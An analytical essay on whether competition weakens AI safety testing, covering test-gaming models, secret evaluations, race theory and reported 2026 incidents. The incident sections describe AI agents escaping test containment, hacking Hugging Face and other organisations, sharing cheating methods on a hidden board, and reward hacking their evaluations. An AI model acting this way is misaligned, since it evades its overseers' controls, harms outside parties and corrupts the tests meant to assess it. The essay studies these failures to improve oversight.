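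The public has the opposite interest. Someone who initially sees a 50 percent chance that the model has the ability should lower that to 39 percent after two weeks of searching without finding it, and to 10 percent after ten weeks. Both searches end in a pass, so the result means little without a record of how hard the testers looked.

Some developers promise thorough testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that commits a developer to testing with the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Even so, the framework describes the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model might do in use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful ability.

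Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming test results can help a developer, because evidence that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its skill. This gives developers some reason to test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities when a high score has no consequences. If a score above some threshold would delay the release, the most profitable result may be an impressive score just below it.

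### An example with four hazards

Suppose, for illustration, that a model poses four equally important hazards, and that e units of effort on a hazard give the model a safety score of 1 − 0.5^e against it, so each unit removes half of the remaining danger. True safety is the average score across the four hazards. A developer with 8 units of effort maximizes true safety by putting 2 into each hazard, which gives 0.75.

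Now suppose the test covers only two of the hazards and the developer knows which. The developer can raise its score by spending all its effort on those two. If a rival comes close to releasing a competing model, the developer may have time for only 4 units.

| Total effort | Hazards the developer works on | Test score | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | All four | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 8 | Only the two in the test | 0.94 | 0.47 |
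| 4 | All four | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Only the two in the test | 0.75 | 0.375 |

A hurried developer that trains its model only to pass the safety test gets the same score as a careful developer that works on all aspects of safety, even though the hurried developer's model is only half as safe. Anyone who sees only the scores will miss the effect of competition.

Suppose the pass mark is 0.75. A developer that would otherwise do no safety work must spend at least 4 units, which raises true safety from 0 to 0.375. But a developer that would have spent 8 units across all four hazards can pass by spending only 4, and a nearby rival gives it a reason to do so.

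The test can also lower true safety without reducing anyone's total effort. A hurried developer that spread its 4 units evenly would reach a true safety of 0.50 but fail the test. To pass, it has to abandon two of the hazards, which reduces its true safety to 0.375.

Raising the pass mark would not solve this. A mark of 0.94 would force developers to spend 8 units, but true safety could still be as low as 0.47. However high the mark, a developer could meet it with true safety still below 0.50. If the test covered all four hazards, developers would need at least 8 units to average 0.75, and a model that reached that mark would have true safety of at least 0.75.

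The example assumes that work on one hazard doesn't reduce the others. If a single improvement protected against all four, testing for two would give a fair indication of protection against the other two.

### Keeping the test secret

Testers can't cover every hazard if they don't know what all the hazards are. Truong and colleagues ask whether a tester can still get a developer to work on the missing ones. Their model is a game between an evaluator and a developer. Many tasks matter to society, some more than others, and the evaluator wants a model that does well on all of them, weighted by importance. However, the evaluator knows only some of the tasks. The game has three stages:

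1. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and how it will score them.
2. The developer chooses a model.
3. The evaluator makes any random choices and publishes the score, which is the developer's whole reward.

Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks and omits any, no scoring rule can guarantee that the developer builds the best model for society. Any useful scoring rule must rate some models below the top. If one of these does well enough on an omitted task to outweigh everything else, it is better for society, but the developer still builds the model with the top score. This is a worst-case result. A fixed test can work well if performance on the omitted tasks happens to improve along with performance on the tested ones.

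They propose that the evaluator draw one task at random from those it has and keep it secret until the developer has finished. The developer's best strategy is then to prepare for every task it thinks might come up, focusing on the most likely ones.

In the example with four hazards, suppose the developer thinks each is equally likely to come up. Its expected score then equals its model's true safety. With 8 units, it spreads its effort evenly and expects 0.75. With 4 units, spreading its effort evenly is still best and gives an expected score of 0.50, whereas training for only two hazards would lower that to 0.375. The hurried developer therefore no longer expects the same score as the careful one.

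This works even if the evaluator knows about only two of the hazards, provided that the developer doesn't know which two and thinks any of the four could come up. The secrecy also hides the gaps in the evaluator's knowledge, so the developer may work on hazards that the evaluator has never considered.

#### How much the developer's beliefs matter

The developer may misjudge which tasks are likely. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most

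4 × B × TV

B is the largest possible difference between two models on any single task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's beliefs about the tasks' importance are from their true importance. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two across all tasks.

Suppose the developer thinks two of the four hazards each have a 30 percent chance of coming up and the other two each have a 20 percent chance. Every belief is off by 5 percentage points, so TV is 0.1. B is about 1, so the loss is at most 0.4. The actual loss is only about 0.005, because the developer moves little of its effort, so the bound is very cautious. Once TV passes 0.25, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and gives no information.

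The most important assumption is that the developer knows the hazards. If it knows of only two, it will spend everything on those two no matter how secret the test is, and true safety will be 0.47. Truong and colleagues think developers have recently tended to be well informed, and mention OpenAI's investment in difficult mathematics and science tests. But those tests measure abilities that a developer wants to sell, so they are weaker evidence that developers know about hazards they would rather not find.

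Even a secret test gives the developer no reason to act on a hazard it has discovered unless the developer also believes that the evaluator might know about that hazard.

#### Secret tests with a pass mark

In Truong and colleagues' game, every improvement in the score raises the developer's reward, but this isn't true when there is a pass mark. Suppose the evaluator secretly draws one of the four hazards and requires a score of 0.75 on it. A hurried developer with 4 units is certain to fail if it spreads them evenly, but passes half the time if it spends 2 units on each of two hazards. The developer then still trains to the test, by betting on which hazard will be drawn, and true safety is again 0.375.

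The gamble is more attractive if the developer can try again after failing, and less so if the model has to pass on several hazards at once. If two hazards were drawn secretly, the same developer would have only a one-in-six chance of passing.

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) gives a reason to publish what a test will cover. He compares exams with speed traps and argues that people who find learning hard need concentrated incentives, which means telling them exactly what the exam requires. Suppose a pass is worth 6 units of effort to a developer. Preparing for a published test of two hazards takes 4 units, so it is worth doing. If the evaluator instead draws one of four hazards in secret, preparing for each takes 2 units but raises the chance of passing by 25 percentage points, which is worth only 1.5 units, so the developer does better to prepare for none.

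A pupil who gives up in this way learns nothing. If the test is compulsory, a developer that gives up can't release its model, so the public is no less safe. But if the test only earns an optional certificate, the developer can release the model without having done any of the work, and a published test might have been better.

### What repeated tests reveal

A secret test becomes less secret each time the evaluator uses it. Suppose the evaluator in the example has tests for only two hazards and draws one each round, both equally often. The developer starts by thinking all four hazards are equally likely to be tested, as if it had seen each come up once. It then updates its estimates by counting which ones come up, and divides 8 units of effort to maximize its expected score.

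| Rounds so far | Developer's estimate for each hazard the evaluator tests | Average test score | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 38% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 46% | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 47% | 0.94 | 0.47 |

After 30 rounds, the developer has stopped working on the other two hazards. Someone following the scores would see steady progress while the model became more dangerous.

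Truong and colleagues derive a limit on the damage when the developer knows all the tasks and starts with accurate beliefs about their importance. If there are N tasks and the evaluator reveals k of them in each of t rounds, the loss is at most

4 × B × kt / (kt + N)

An evaluator has to choose between a more reliable score and keeping the tasks secret for longer. With 400 tasks and B equal to 1, revealing one task per round keeps the loss below 0.1 for ten rounds, while revealing ten per round raises that limit to 0.8. But a score based on a single task depends heavily on luck. With 100 tasks, averaging ten of them instead of using one reduces the random variation in the score by about 70 percent.

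An evaluator can avoid part of this trade-off by continually updating its tests to cover what they miss. Truong and colleagues simulated this with tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions. They assumed that performance depended on eight skills, of which the evaluator could test only four. Without corrections, the loss kept growing. When the evaluator shifted 10 or 20 percent of its test towards neglected areas each round, the loss rose at first and then fell. The results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated them, which they say is how many public tests work. The simulation illustrates their theory but does not show how real developers respond.

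Evaluators can find gaps in their tests by auditing them or by collecting reports from users whose models have failed. User reports are a poor way to find gaps that could lead to a catastrophe, because they arrive only after a failure the test was meant to prevent. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private tests are harder for the public to check.

Keeping the test tasks secret does little to prevent weak elicitation if the developer runs the test itself, because it can still stop searching for dangerous abilities early on any task. The search has to be done by someone who does not lose by finding one.

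### What a pass takes for granted

Even a tester with no reason to be lenient can pass a dangerous model. Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions behind the claim that a model is safe because it failed to do dangerous things in a test:

- The testers have thought of every important way the model could cause harm. In the example with four hazards, this assumption fails when the test covers only two.
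- The proxy tasks are a good guide to the real danger. A model that fails a proxy task must also be unable to do the dangerous task, even by some route the testers did not expect.
- The testers have brought out everything that the model can do.

Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is a person misusing the model. Testers can ask experts what such a person would try, and give themselves better access to the model than the person would have. Justifying them is much harder when the danger is a model acting on its own, because it might find methods that no human would think of. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) adds that every evaluation assumes a model's behaviour under test is informative about its behaviour in use, which may not be true of a model that can tell the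 two apart.

Developers also use tests to predict whether their next model will be dangerous. They look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the gap between the two is long enough, and the tests frequent enough, for someone to notice the warning and stop. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can yet predict how long the gap will be, or whether there will be one. Competitive pressure makes the warning easier to miss if it leads a developer to train faster without testing more often.

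Barnett and Thiergart propose that regators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Development would have to stop if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. This would keep a developer from benefiting from a narrow test just because nobody had asked what it left out. But the reviewers would need to judge the justifications well, and a developer in a hurry would have a reason to write persuasive ones.

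### How a low standard can reduce safety

A weak standard can lower safety even if everyone can measure safety perfectly. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. Each pays for its own safety work. They share the revenue from the final product, and a safer product earns more.

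In the model's basic example, the developer and the second company split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. Suppose a regulator requires the second company to bring the product up to at least 0.4, which is below the level the two already reach. The developer then knows that the product will reach 0.4 even if it contributes nothing. Under the model's formulas, the developer earns more by doing no safety work, because it saves more than it loses in revenue. The second company does all the work and stops at 0.4, so the regulation lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

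Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard has this effect in a wide range of similar cases. The effect occurs only when the standard is no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway. A demanding standard for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must contribute at least 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more. Each company was willing to do extra work if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the regulation ensures that it can.

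The study includes no competing developers, so it does not show how rivalry would change the result. Its regulator also sets a minimum for actual safety rather than for a test score. Still, the study gives another reason to worry about a low pass mark. If regulators test only finished products, the developer of the underlying model can leave safety work to its customers, and one racing to release would presumably welcome that.

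### When a test could make racing safer

Competition might encourage safety work if developers must pass the right test. Suppose that two rivals would each release a model after 4 units of effort, with a true safety of 0.50. If a regulator requires an average score of 0.75 across all four hazards, both must spend 8 units, so neither falls behind by doing the extra work. The fastest way to release a model is then to make it safer. Students in Tiokhin and Derex's guessing game beat their rivals by leaving work undone, but a developer facing this test could get ahead only by working faster or finding better methods.

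This depends on four conditions:

- The test must be valid, so that a higher score means a safer model.
- It must be demanding enough to require more than developers would have done anyway.
- It must either cover all the hazards or be hard to predict.
- Every competitor must have to pass. If one can release a model without the test, the others lose time by taking it, and they will press for an easier test or look for ways around it.

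Competition does more harm when the test is narrow and predictable, because the closer a rival is, the less time a developer has for work that won't affect its score. A test of released models also can't prevent earlier harm, such as the theft of a dangerous model during development.

A regulator could go further and reward developers for being safer than their rivals. Bornstein and colleagues propose comparing approved models in random pairs and giving the developer of the safer one a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. They prove that every developer taking part would then spend more than the threshold requires. If the premium's value to developers were spread evenly between nothing and £50 million, then by their formula a developer that valued it at £40 million would spend £16 million more on safety than it needs to pass. In their numerical examples, the premium raised compliance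 by about 20 percent and participation by about 15 percent.

Faster approval would suit developers in a race particularly well, because they could gain time by being safer. But Bornstein and colleagues assume that the regulator can measure safety accurately as a single number. If that number came from a test of only two out of four hazards, a developer might respond to the premium by raising its effort from 4 units to 12 while working only on those two. Its score would rise from 0.75 to 0.98, but its true safety would rise only from 0.375 to 0.49, which is still below the 0.50 it could have reached by spreading the original 4 units evenly across all four.

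## How AI developers have tested models under competition

Long before there was much of an AI industry to observe, researchers worried that rivalry would make developers careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between teams that can each finish sooner by taking fewer precautions, and predicts when they will be most careless. Developers' behaviour since then provides a rough check on the model.

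### A race in which precautions cost time

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, the most capable team usually wins, because a team that drops every precaution raises its c − s by at most 1.

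A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth e × s. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the races that the team would have won anyway, which are one in n. Gain and cost balance at

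s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. A team with many rivals seldom wins, so it seldom pays for its own carelessness, but it gains as much as ever from cutting a corner. More teams therefore means less safety.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins, but only by taking so little care that the runner-up would not gain by taking even less. The leader's safety is then its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

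Armstrong and colleagues also analyze the case where each team knows only its own capability. The table shows the chance of disaster in all three cases, calculated from their formulas with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

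In the first row, two teams that don't know which is ahead or by how much both take full precautions, so finding out can only reduce safety. The leader cuts its precautions if it learns that its rival is close behind, but has none left to add if it learns that it is far ahead.

There are exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, a race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can also reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With the importance of skill (µ) at 6 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 percent.

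A team that loses this AI race also suffers from the winner's carelessness, unlike the scientists in Hill and Stein's model. But the AI race model has only one race and one winner, while real developers release one AI system after another and can recover a lost lead, which should reduce the pressure. The race model also doesn't include safety tests, so it applies to them only if testing is one of the precautions that slow a developer down.

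AI developers publish scores for their models, so they know roughly where they stand relative to one another. The full-knowledge case is therefore the closest to reality, and it implies that developers would be least careful when a rival is close.

### How long testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes a cut from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. Some researchers inside the company also said that it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

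When Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks. According to The Decoder, the framework combines automated tests with in-depth reviews. Automation could justify shorter tests, since a computer may finish in a day what used to take people weeks. Frequent releases could also explain them. A developer that spends two weeks testing each of twelve models a year does about as much testing as one that spends six months on a single model, but its testers have much less time to explore any new ability. GPT-4 is also only one point of comparison.

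Testers outside the companies made similar complaints in July 2026. Some of those interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* had only days to study a model before its release, down from weeks in the past. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit, so they couldn't run large tests.

Haste is only part of their explanation. Harder tests also use more computing power, and some need expensive material. The head of one testing company, asked to build a more difficult hacking test, said that information about one unpublished software flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, said testers get short deadlines and limited access because they depend on companies to let them in voluntarily. Testers who want to come back have to stay on good terms with the companies.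 A developer without rivals could exploit that dependence too, although it would have less reason to hurry testers.

All of these accounts describe outside testing as more constrained than before, but they come from people who would benefit from more time and access. The accounts also don't cover how much testing the companies' own staff did.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' written policies give more direct evidence that rivals influence safety requirements. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced a clause allowing the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards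 "at a level more protective". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The clause makes some sense for misuse, because refusing to help criminals prevents less harm if they can already get help from a rival's unprotected model. It makes much less sense for dangers that come from the model itself, since a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own models less likely to escape from a test.

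Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, once had a stricter rule. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

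This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues predict for a team that knows its rivals' progress, which is that its safety depends on the size of its lead. A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most advanced models. The race model can't be used to assess this argument because all its teams have the same preferences, so one team's withdrawal only reduces the number of competitors. In the table's second row, going from five ignorant teams to four would cut the chance of disaster from 60 to 50 percent.

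Anthropic's old promise may also have made its tests less trustworthy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the promise, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a finding of danger could have forced a commercially disastrous slowdown. He did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* treats his account as evidence that voluntary rules fail under competition. His account also suggests a difficult choice for regulators, because developers have less to fear from an honest test when a bad result changes nothing, but such a test also does less to protect anyone.

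Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises, and gives three examples of developers interpreting their rules in their own favour:

- OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at hacking but argued that some of the safeguards this seemed to trigger applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for that ability.
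- Google released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. It first said that its evaluations of the older model covered the new release, then that it had done additional ones.
- xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released one that scored 71.9 percent, on the grounds that the model was for coding. A later model scored 49 percent.

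The last score could reflect either training to the test or a real improvement in honesty, and we can't tell which from the score alone. All three companies had a release to protect, but Gallagher doesn't show that a particular rival's progress prompted any of these decisions.

### Safety tests that became accidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

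According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had two warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised another alert, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The attack came about two weeks later. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

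Researchers at Anthropic at first took the incident as proof that their own approach was safer. In late July, the company disclosed that its test agents had also attacked outside companies. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had accidentally left the test systems connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that the faulty tests dated back to April. Axios reports that Meta also admitted that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

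In September, Anthropic reported another instance of unauthorised access, and outside researchers said they had evidence linking OpenAI's agents to a cyberattack in May.

A test of a dangerous ability has to contain the model as well as measure it. These tests failed to contain the models, and OpenAI's probably failed to measure them too. Its agents shared ways of cheating on a hidden message board, and METR's investigators thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation was scoring them. A score from such a test is weak evidence of how well a model performs the intended task.

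Anthropic's open connection looks like poor execution, since a more thorough check of the setup would probably have caught it. The decision on 27 June is harder to judge without knowing what information the staff got from the alert. Careful, unhurried testers might also have had some of these failures, because models were improving quickly and old containment methods may have stopped working. As Chan told Axios, it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builder.

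### Whether investigators blame haste

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out the company's plan for preventing another incident. The plan's four headings cover research system security, monitoring, model alignment and incident response. None concerns release schedules or competitors, but a company facing lawsuits would have good reason not to volunteer that it had been rushing.

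For the outside investigation, two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to gain an independent understanding of how the models had behaved (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to the version published by Redwood Research, they covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the warning in May. Studying the agents can show why they attacked, but an investigator would need to ask the people involved why they let the test continue.

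METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access investigators would need, including complete transcripts, training data, the models themselves and interviews with staff. The interviews would be the most likely source of evidence about deadlines.

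California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after an investigation that included a subpoena. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He later wrote that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. These are allegations, and no court had ruled on them when he made them.

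Even if Bonta proves the claims, wanting to grow is a different motive from rivalry. A company with no competitors might still rush to earn money sooner or to impress investors before going public, as both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to do.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singled it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Similar failures at several companies count against the idea that one company's culture was to blame. But the same pattern would be expected if the companies were all hurrying because of each other, or if advanced models are simply difficult to contain.

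There is better evidence that rivalry affected other decisions at OpenAI. Hindustan Times reports that the company put its newest model to work on a famous mathematical problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. This is competitive pressure in the sense used here, because OpenAI was reacting to what it thought a rival had done. Nobody has published similar evidence about why a safety test was short or badly contained.

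California's lawsuit against OpenAI may eventually produce evidence about how the company tested its models under competition. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky. If the case goes ahead, his office can demand internal messages and question employees under oath.

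### Pauses after public incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, despite having close rivals. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

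In September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got around its network controls, then paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

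The table compares the date when each decision became public with what the public already knew.

| Decision | Became public | Incident already public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | 18 August | Attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's halt to external hacking tests | 31 August | Attacks by its own test agents |
| Pledges by both companies to admit embedded evaluators | 12 September | Both of the above, and new cases that week |
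| OpenAI's wider pause | By 25 September | Its agents' probing of US government websites |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | All of the above |

All five pauses came after public incidents. An incident gives a developer new information about its tests, so it makes sense to stop and fix them. It also changes the developer's incentives, because customers, regulators and courts begin to look at how carefully it tests, which they could not see before. The pauses therefore show that developers can stop when they have rivals, but not that they were testing carefully before the incidents.

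OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned release, because its own tests went badly, without waiting for the model to cause an accident. This is the best evidence against the claim that rivalry overrides testing. OpenAI may have acted partly because another public failure would have been so damaging, in which case the earlier incidents contributed to the decision.

The delay may also have been short. By about the start of December, a successor called GPT-6.2 Astra had appeared in an independent comparison by the testing company Gray Swan. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that it had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8 percent of attempts across 25 scenarios. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The low rate is consistent with OpenAI having used the delay to fix something, although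 reward hacking is only one kind of misbehaviour.

The industry kept releasing models. Ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September, according to a Nikkei count cited by NDTV, which puts the number of new or updated models from the main American developers at 10 to 12 or more. A developer that paused that month could not assume that its competitors would pause too.

### Evaluators inside the company

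The pledges of 12 September were unusual because competition seemed to raise standards. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators a place inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would match that promise. Armstrong and colleagues had suggested that trust between teams and agreements to take more care could make a race safer.

What OpenAI delivered was narrower. It announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

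- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will check OpenAI's alignment tests for gaps.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI responded that evaluators can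 ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of organisations but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Their time is also limited, to four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. These terms give Apollo more independence than a garage or auditor that depends on pleasing its client, though OpenAI still chose the evaluators and agreed the scope of their work.

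Transluce's task is the most relevant to whether rivalry harms testing, because it will judge the tests rather than the models. Transluce also plans to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, with information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. However, it will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### The missing measurements

Hill and Stein had three things for studying protein structures that researchers lack for studying AI safety tests. One is a comparison group. The structural genomics groups also solved protein structures, without much concern for being first, but nobody builds the most advanced AI models with so little concern for it. Government institutes test models without racing to release them, but they don't decide when a developer's own testing should end.

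A partial substitute would be to compare one developer's tests of its different models. If the tests were shorter and missed more problems when a rival's release was close, competition would be a more likely cause than the general difficulty of testing advanced models. Researchers would need to account for differences between the models, since a minor update may need less testing than a new model.

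That comparison would also require a record of how much testing each model received, and no such record is public. The public has only a few remarks about testing that lasted months, weeks or days, made by different people about different kinds of test. A useful record would give the staff hours, the computing power used, and the time between a model's final version and its release. It would also cover testing during training, because a long test just before release may come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, wrote on X, as quoted by Axios, that a smart misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests.

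The most important thing missing is a score for the quality of the tests themselves. Gray Swan pays for its public assessments and controls the conclusions, but it grades models rather than tests, and a good model may have had a poor safety test. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that most testing still takes place inside the companies. It also reports that in November Anthropic criticised tests that rely on single questions, because a model may behave differently as a conversation develops. Developers may use such tests because they are in a hurry or because nobody has a better method.

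Two independent teams could estimate how much a test misses by examining the same model. Suppose one team finds 12 dangerous behaviours, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 12, so it probably finds about half of all the model's dangerous behaviours. That suggests a total of about 20, of which the first team missed about 8. The estimate would be too low if both teams looked in the same places, as they might if they had learned their methods from the same developer.
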